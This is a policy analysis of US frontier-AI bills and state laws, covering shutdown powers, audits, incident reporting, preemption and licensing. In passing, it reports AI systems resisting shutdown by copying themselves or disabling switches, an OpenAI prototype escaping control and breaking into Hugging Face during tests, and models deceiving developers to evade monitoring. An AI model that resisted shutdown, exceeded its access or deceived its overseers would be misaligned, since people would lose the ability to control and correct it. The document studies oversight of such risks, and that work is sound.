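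A shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, but the harm would be more serious at a hospital or an electricity company. The bill tells DHS to consider slower service, backup systems and a switch to an earlier version of the model when it writes its rules. Congress could require the secretary to try these measures before a full shutdown unless they would clearly fail. It could also require developers to rehearse them with their most important customers, and let those customers ask a court for an exception.

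This objection hardly applies to a model that a company uses only for research. Pausing the OpenAI prototype for a week because of a false alarm would have delayed some experiments but would not have cut off any customers. An emergency power is therefore easiest to justify for internal models, which the House bill may not cover.

Officials might also use the power to punish a company they dislike. This fear is realistic because, by late August, a judge had found that the Pentagon violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Under the House bill, the secretary could issue an order under a vague standard, keep it in force indefinitely and refuse freedom of information requests for the company's nonpublic information. A short expiry date would help most. If an order lapsed after seven days unless a judge extended it, the government would have to show its evidence quickly. Congress could also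 require the secretary to publish a summary of the reasons for an order and report within days how DHS had treated other models with the same fault.

The hardest objection to answer is that a shutdown order cannot recall copies of a model. If a developer has published the weights, switching off its own servers would not stop others from running the model on theirs. The bill's definition would probably not cover a company that publishes weights but offers no hosted service. Semafor adds that a capable model might resist a shutdown, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried both.

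Frequent shutdown drills and a switch outside the model's control would reduce the risk that a model resists shutdown. For models with published weights, the government would have to act before release or, afterward, order cloud companies to stop running the copies they could identify. Such an order would not reach copies on private computers or foreign servers, and it could also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to help contain and reconstruct the July intrusion.

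## The FRONTIER Act: oversight through independent audits

A shutdown power is of little use if officials do not know which models a developer is running or how well it controls them. The most detailed plan in Congress for getting this information relies on private auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first version on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

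The draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its part on frontier models would have had CAISI license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that large developers would have to hire to examine their safety practices twice a year. The draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Your AI Reference (2026). These duties would have expired after three years.

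The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Much of the criticism concerned a clause that would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

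The sponsors narrowed the clause on state laws and added an emergency power to suspend a model. They gave CAISI's role to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and dropped the draft's three-year expiry date and its protections for whistleblowers. Anyone could report a serious incident to the under secretary in confidence, but the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. ARI, the advocacy group, slightly overstated the problem when it complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

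### Who is covered and what they must publish

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report serious incidents |
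| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

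The computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order. King supports the bill but points out two gaps in its coverage. First, the audits apply only to companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that spent well over $10 billion but earned nothing would avoid them. Second, the under secretary may raise the computing threshold but may not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

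A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This requirement is a little like licensing, but the statement covers only ownership and contact details, and the bill gives the under secretary no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

A large developer's safety plan, or "frontier AI framework", must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. It must also explain how the company protects the model's weights from theft and decides whether to release the model or use it internally.

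The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

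The under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the plans. The bill mostly lists topics that the requirements must address. For example, a plan must identify risk thresholds, but the developer chooses where to set them. Commerce might try to add stricter limits in its rules, since the list is only a minimum. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept Commerce's broader reading.

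A company would have to follow any plan it published. The U.S. attorney general, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

### Two kinds of audit

Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its plan. The auditor would need relevant experience but not a license, and could not have a financial interest in the developer or accept pay that depends on the audit's result.

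For a very large developer, an independent verification organization would also judge whether the plan itself was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for comparing the two, so honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

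To get a license, an organization would have to show the under secretary its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and how it planned to keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to find that the methods were adequate and that the organization was independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete or the organization lost its independence. An organization would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair, and could show that the developer had failed to make it.

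The developer would have to give the organization unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including for models used only internally. At least every six months, the organization would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. This is a large improvement on the White House accord, under which auditors report to the company's own board.

The bill is weaker on enforcing the report's recommendations. If the report recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the organization then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. A developer could face penalties for refusing access or failing to reply, but the bill sets none for rejecting the recommendations. Commerce might be able to require some changes, because its rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Without such a rule, a developer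 could explain why it disagreed with the report and make no changes.

A developer would not have to wait for an audit before releasing a model. If it released one a week after a report, officials might not see an auditor's view of it for almost six months. The under secretary could order an extra assessment sooner. An organization that learned its last favorable finding no longer held would have seven days to report this.

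### Incident reports

Any frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If people are in immediate danger, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal models every three months.

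These duties fit the Hugging Face incident better than the House kill switch bill does, because they cover internal models and do not exempt a loss of control during a test. They might still have changed little in the final days, because OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, well within 72 hours.

An earlier report would have been more useful, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the warning signs of May and June. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models.

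### When the commerce secretary could stop a model

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer.

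The secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to make written findings and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, with new findings each time. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

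Each order would have to describe the source of the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress would get a copy within three days. After the June order against Anthropic, members of Congress had to ask for much of this information.

The developer would have less protection in the first few weeks. It could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would run the hearing and decide the result. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. Under this bill, a shutdown as long as the 18-day one in June could begin and end before any judge considered the evidence.

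The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order as arbitrary or unlawful, and would have to set a schedule within 10 days of receiving the case.

The bill also tries to stop officials from using older laws for the same purpose. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. But the June letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A secretary who wanted to avoid the new procedure could cite those grounds again, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

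In the water utility example, the secretary could issue a provisional order before Monday's launch, and its 45 days would cover the month that the testers want. The order could restrict the model to utilities, or allow the launch once the developer added particular safeguards. But even if the testers are right that the model is dangerous, an attack on one utility might not meet the definition of catastrophe, which would leave them no case for an order. Such an attack might not seriously injure more than 50 people, and a loss of water service is not obviously property damage.

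### Trahan's revised version

As of early September, the bill was still in the two House committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, according to Targeted News Service.

The main change is that the new version would not override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill without Republican support would probably still need President Trump's signature.

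The revision keeps a new regulator in the Commerce Department, independent verification organizations, and a power to block dangerous models. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, which would require every developer to stay within a set level of risk or use particular safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers instead write their own plans, and auditors choose how to judge them. Supporters prefer this because they expect any technical standard that Congress writes into law to go out of date.

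### Whether private auditors can do the job

One argument for private auditors is that they can change their tests without waiting for Congress. King adds that regulators may one day need to look at something other than the model. The idea of using private auditors goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them.

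Private organizations could also recruit people the government might struggle to hire, such as insurance specialists and former engineers from AI companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a supporter quoted in *What They're Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, thinks outside evaluation would quickly build expertise beyond "exec branch scrambles" and show what developers are doing internally. The turmoil at CAISI in the fall strengthened this argument.

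But the government would still need enough experts to tell a good testing method from a bad one. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The July bill authorizes no money for the new under secretary's office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registration.

The system would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules and would then need time to review applications. Very large developers would have a year from the first license to retain an organization, which would have up to six months to deliver its first report. If everyone used the full time allowed, that report would arrive more than two years after the bill became law, and AI companies now release several major models in that time.

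The most serious worry is that auditors would depend on the companies they audit. Each developer would choose its own auditor, and there are only a handful of very large developers, so an auditor that upset one could lose much of its income. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants an auditor known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid an auditor known to be strict.

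The licensing rules, by contrast, give auditors a good reason to report faults in writing. An organization could lose its license for overlooking a fault, but could keep it if it reported the fault and recommended a repair. However, the bill weakens another incentive by protecting auditors from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an organization only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct was the cause.

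Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the verification model, supports the bill, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under these rules, they would answer almost entirely to the under secretary, whom the commerce secretary appoints. An administration close to the industry could license lenient auditors, and one hostile to a developer could pressure that developer's auditor. Congress would get a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, its investigative agency, on whether the auditors were still independent. Congress could go further by having Commerce assign auditors to developers and pay them from a common fee.

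The other main objection is that companies would write the rules for themselves. This is a fair criticism of the middle tier, where the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own plan. Developers would have a reason to make their plans vaguer, because a company that promises more risks a large fine if it falls short. The objection is weaker for the very large developers, because an outside organization would judge whether their plans were adequate, though those developers might be able to ignore its advice.

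Even with these faults, the bill would give officials far more information than they can demand today. Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 inventory of existing laws, had called the June draft "net-negative as written". He thought the July bill had flaws too, but called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would also make developers hire outside evaluators, but according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The 2023 proposal by Anthropic co-founder Clark relied on government licenses to prevent this.

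To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

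Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. He is right about the states, where a legislature can now try to pass a law allowing such orders and a court might grant one in a lawsuit. The draft would stop both from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The argument is less convincing for the federal government, which has no statute that clearly lets it ask a court to block a model for being dangerous. The draft would create that power, which, unlike an export order, could also keep a model from American users. In June, however, officials took Anthropic's models offline with a single letter, without going to a judge. If courts decided that the new procedure replaced that option, the government would have a firmer legal basis for blocking models but would have to act more slowly.

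Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to block than the July FRONTIER Act would. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and any challenge comes later. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before an order could take effect. In the water utility example, Commerce would have to prepare a full technical case and persuade a judge before Monday.

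After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reasons to want a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act would also give its emergency power to the same official who sent the June letter. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch". Congress could address much of this concern by letting an emergency order take effect immediately but expire within days unless a judge weighed the harm on both sides and extended it.

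The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on company security and notes that it addresses containment failures and the automation of AI research.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other problems. A narrower clause on state law could answer Calvin's objection, but evaluators would still certify themselves, and Congress would have to pass another law before Commerce could set standards for them.

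## State laws and the dispute over federal override

The clause on state law that Anthropic promised to revise matters because California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and Congress has not. Any federal bill therefore has to settle whether to preempt, or override, those laws.

### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

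A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Members of Congress have borrowed heavily from this law, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that parts of the Great American AI Act copy it almost word for word.

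Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers share some of the duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, the law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities, even if the company has broken no law.

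Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It now requires the same safety plans and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Unlike California, New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write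 detailed rules.

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. Its definitions are largely the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it also makes large developers hire independent auditors.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
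| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad | None stated in the law |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Audit rules not yet in force in July 2026 |

### The first year of SB 53

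The public can see little of what SB 53 has produced. The law exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary until 2027, and that summary will not name companies.

The published safety plans are easier to judge, and their quality varies. Bullock, who supports light-touch laws of this kind, calls xAI's plan a bare-bones document that covers the company's practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, because the law lists the topics a plan must cover but sets no minimum quality. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out before the law took effect that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney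 general's suspicions.

The Hugging Face intrusion in July exposed a gap in the reporting duty. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. California could argue that this clause applied because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, but it would also have to show that the behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the intrusion to California, even though it was one of the year's most serious known losses of control.

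In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, because acting too early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

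This is a good defense of a first law, but it depends on the evidence reaching people who can use it. With a reporting duty this narrow, the state may not receive the evidence.

### What the state laws leave out

These states have mainly gained one of the five powers, the power to see. None of the three laws relies on state officials to test a model. Illinois comes closest with its audits, but it does not license the auditors, and the companies pay them. Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being lenient, as he also does under Anthropic's draft bill. He thinks the problem in Illinois is that the state lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing program for technology companies based in other states, not that the law was badly drafted.

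California's law gives the state no power to delay a release, and the laws in New York and Illinois also rely on disclosure and penalties. In the water utility example, the developer could launch on Monday as long as it published its report by then. The report might not mention the utility, since the law covers only catastrophic risks and lets a developer redact details to protect public safety. If the developer had broken its own plan, the attorney general could sue, but probably only after the launch.

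California can only penalize a developer for breaking a plan that the developer wrote. It cannot order the developer to change a model. New York's new office might use its rules to demand better plans. But Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

California has a fairly strong check on the government, because the attorney general has to win a civil case before a company must pay a penalty.

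States also lack the classified information that federal testers can use, including the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model. A state official who reads a developer's summary of its cyber tests cannot check it the way federal testers can. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government, but a state law cannot require federal officials to share information in return.

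### The Senate negotiators' offer

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also owe a duty of care. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the talks. They had published no text, so these terms, summarized by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, come from Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters.

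A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example. No statute lists everything a careful driver does, so after an accident a court asks what a reasonable driver would have done. The Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would let officials check a company's precautions before an accident happened.

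A duty of care would go further than SB 53. A company can comply with California's law by following a weak plan, but under a duty of care, having a weak plan might be a violation. The standard could also become stricter as safety methods improve, without a new act of Congress. But developers could not be sure in advance what counts as reasonable. The duty's effect would depend largely on whether Commerce or a court decided that question, and on whether victims could sue.

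Each side would have given something up. Republicans who favor light regulation would have accepted a federal power to block models, and Democrats who favor stricter rules would have accepted the end of state laws that were already in force or about to take effect. Developers would have faced tougher duties in return for having only one set to follow.

The talks soon ran into trouble. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, including concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat. According to Stan, the main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to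 test their models.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell announced her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The case for one federal rulebook

Supporters of an override argue that differing state laws slow American companies and make it harder for them to compete with China. At a Senate hearing in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that it was very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

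Frontier developers still face only a small patchwork, since three states have such laws and the laws are alike by design. A company can write one safety plan for all three and meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The argument for federal override would be much stronger if other states passed conflicting laws, such as by requiring different tests of the same model. California's legislature seems to accept the principle, since SB 53 overrides recent city and county rules on the same subject.

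The better argument is that catastrophic risk is a national security problem, and therefore a federal task. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state, and that the Constitution makes it the natural body to handle national security. An agency cannot build this expertise in a few days during a crisis, so he wants the work to start as soon as possible. Representative Trahan's office made a similar case for the Great American AI Act in June, arguing that the standards in the three state laws "can be better implemented at the federal level", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Under the bill, state attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce those standards.

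But this is mainly an argument for a strong federal law. Congress could create a federal regulator and still leave SB 53 in place, as long as a developer could obey both. The most obvious conflict would be if federal officials wanted to keep a flaw secret while a state required the developer to publish its risk assessment. SB 53 already addresses this by allowing redactions for national security.

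### What an override could cost

Congress rejected an earlier attempt to override state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Commerce Secretary Lutnick supported a revised version. Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it and asked Congress to let states act as "laboratories of democracy", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The vote is an imperfect guide, however, because the moratorium offered almost no federal rules to replace the state ones.

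The Great American AI Act was a harder case because it did offer federal rules, which Bullock thought were the best yet proposed. He opposed the June draft mainly because one clause would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" AI model development. Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized" and named two other California laws that the clause would affect. Bullock would have considered the clause a very reasonable trade if it had covered only state rules on catastrophic risk.

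He expected courts to read it more broadly, by asking what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court reasoned that the sales ban did so in effect. Similarly, a state law on chatbots for children might fall if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Few members of Congress would want to defend overriding a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, but Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override it.

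In his view, the bigger loss would be the laws that states had not yet passed. He expected the risks to grow as models improved, and states to respond in 2027, 2028 and 2029 with laws that were politically impossible in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress passed a modest law and blocked the states from going further, the country might have an inadequate system for years. The three-year limit would reduce this danger but not remove it, because AI changes a lot in three years and Congress could extend the clause.

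A federal replacement can also be weaker than a state law in one respect and stronger in another. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours under New York and Illinois law. But its definition of a critical safety incident did not require harm to anyone, so it might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, while California's definition probably does not. A broad override would have replaced the faster state deadlines to gain the broader federal definition, although one law could easily include both.

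Most parts of the SAFE AI Act, one of the December bills, would not take effect for 18 months. If a bill like that overrode state laws as soon as the president signed it, developers would have few binding duties, state or federal, until the federal rules began. Congress could avoid this gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement starts.

In the coalition letter of September 16, ARI and its co-signers, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, urged senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Reuters had reported the Senate draft five days earlier. The co-signers wanted Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government to write binding safety standards. A duty of care would only partly meet that demand, because it leaves developers to work out what is reasonable.

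Although ARI had called SB 53 inadequate less than a year earlier, it now defended state laws as strong. Its main concern was that states remain free to improve on them. Its president, Brad Carson, had complained in June that the Great American AI Act would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.

### Why the December bills leave stronger state laws in place

None of the three main bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

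The reaction to the June draft probably explains much of the shift. The override turned state legislators, child safety advocates and AI safety groups against a bill that contained many provisions the safety groups wanted. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Democrats also have less reason to offer an override in exchange for a committee vote, because they are about to take control of Congress.

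Dropping the override may still lose the bills Republican votes. Obernolte, who has yet to join Trahan's new version, has long supported preemption. Developers also have less reason to support a federal law that adds to state rules than one that replaces them. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally backed the June draft even though it disliked the audits. President Trump, whose December 2025 order sought to take AI regulation away from the states, might refuse to sign a bill that leaves their laws alone. But the SAFE AI Act, which does leave them alone, has one Republican backer, which suggests that such a bill can still attract some Republican support.

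Including an override would not guarantee a bill's passage either, since it hurt the Great American AI Act and the Senate talks stalled partly over testing. The most likely compromise is therefore a narrow override like the one Bullock would accept, in which Congress could replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only by enacting federal rules on the same subjects.

California and New York have written a milder version of federal override into their own laws. New York's new office can approve a federal law or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. California can do the same if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict as its own. If both states approved the same standard, a developer could follow it for incident reports in both. If the federal standard later became too weak to qualify, California would have to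 withdraw its approval, and its own reporting rule would apply again without any action by Congress.

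## The MONITOR Act and the case for and against licensing

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three main bills on frontier models that is based on licensing. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Independent verification organizations, the private bodies that the FRONTIER Act would also use, would test the models.

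The MONITOR Act would require someone to decide before a launch whether to block the model, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would let a developer launch unless the commerce secretary stepped in. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), an August memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, criticized both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft before it for not requiring that decision.

Schiff had been pressing the administration for months. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), he and four other Democratic senators asked it in August to explain its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk. The following month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

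### A model's path to a license

Hashim and colleagues outline the bill but don't give its timetable, safety standard or appeals process. Those details determine how strict a licensing law is, and past proposals show the options. The options are easiest to follow using the earlier example of a developer whose model, with its safeguards off, can shut down a water utility.

The developer first has to know whether its model needs a license. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test models before release, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, defined "developer"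 broadly enough to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning trains it further on new data. This would stop a company from getting a license for a relatively safe model and then selling a more dangerous version. It might also classify a hospital that adapts a licensed model to its own records as a frontier developer.

A license tied to release would come too late for some models. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so the company would not have needed to apply for a license.

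Next, someone has to test the model. Developers would pay the verification organizations, and that conflict of interest matters more under a licensing law than under the FRONTIER Act, because an unfavorable finding could block a launch. Sexton adds that private companies would have more trouble getting classified information than a government agency would. In the example, a tester might need to know about secret weaknesses in the utility's control system. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would instead give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

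The safety standard is the hardest part to write. The testers found the danger with the safeguards off, while the developer believes the safeguards will hold. If the standard covers only what a model can do, few frontier models will pass from now on. If it covers safeguards, the regulator has to specify how hard testers must try to break them, since nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. One workable rule would be to leave the safeguards on when judging a model that stays on the company's servers, and to have skilled testers attack it for a fixed number of hours first. A model with published weights would have to pass with its safeguards off, because anyone who downloads it can remove them.

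Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) would start with hacking, where tests are fairly objective because a model either exploits a real software flaw or doesn't. It argues that the classified benchmark in Trump's June order already solves the technical problem, so making review binding is now a political choice. That goes a little too far, because a test can show that a model broke into 12 of 40 systems, but somebody still has to decide how many is too many, which depends on how well defended the country's real systems are.

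Congress could leave that decision to the regulator, which might take years to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, draws a warning from a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed the law, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

If the regulator refuses a license, the developer needs written reasons and a court that can act quickly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge could overturn an arbitrary refusal, unless Congress exempted these decisions from review, as it did most export-control decisions. But judges rarely overrule an agency's technical findings. Even a developer that won might get its license only after its competitors had moved on to better models.

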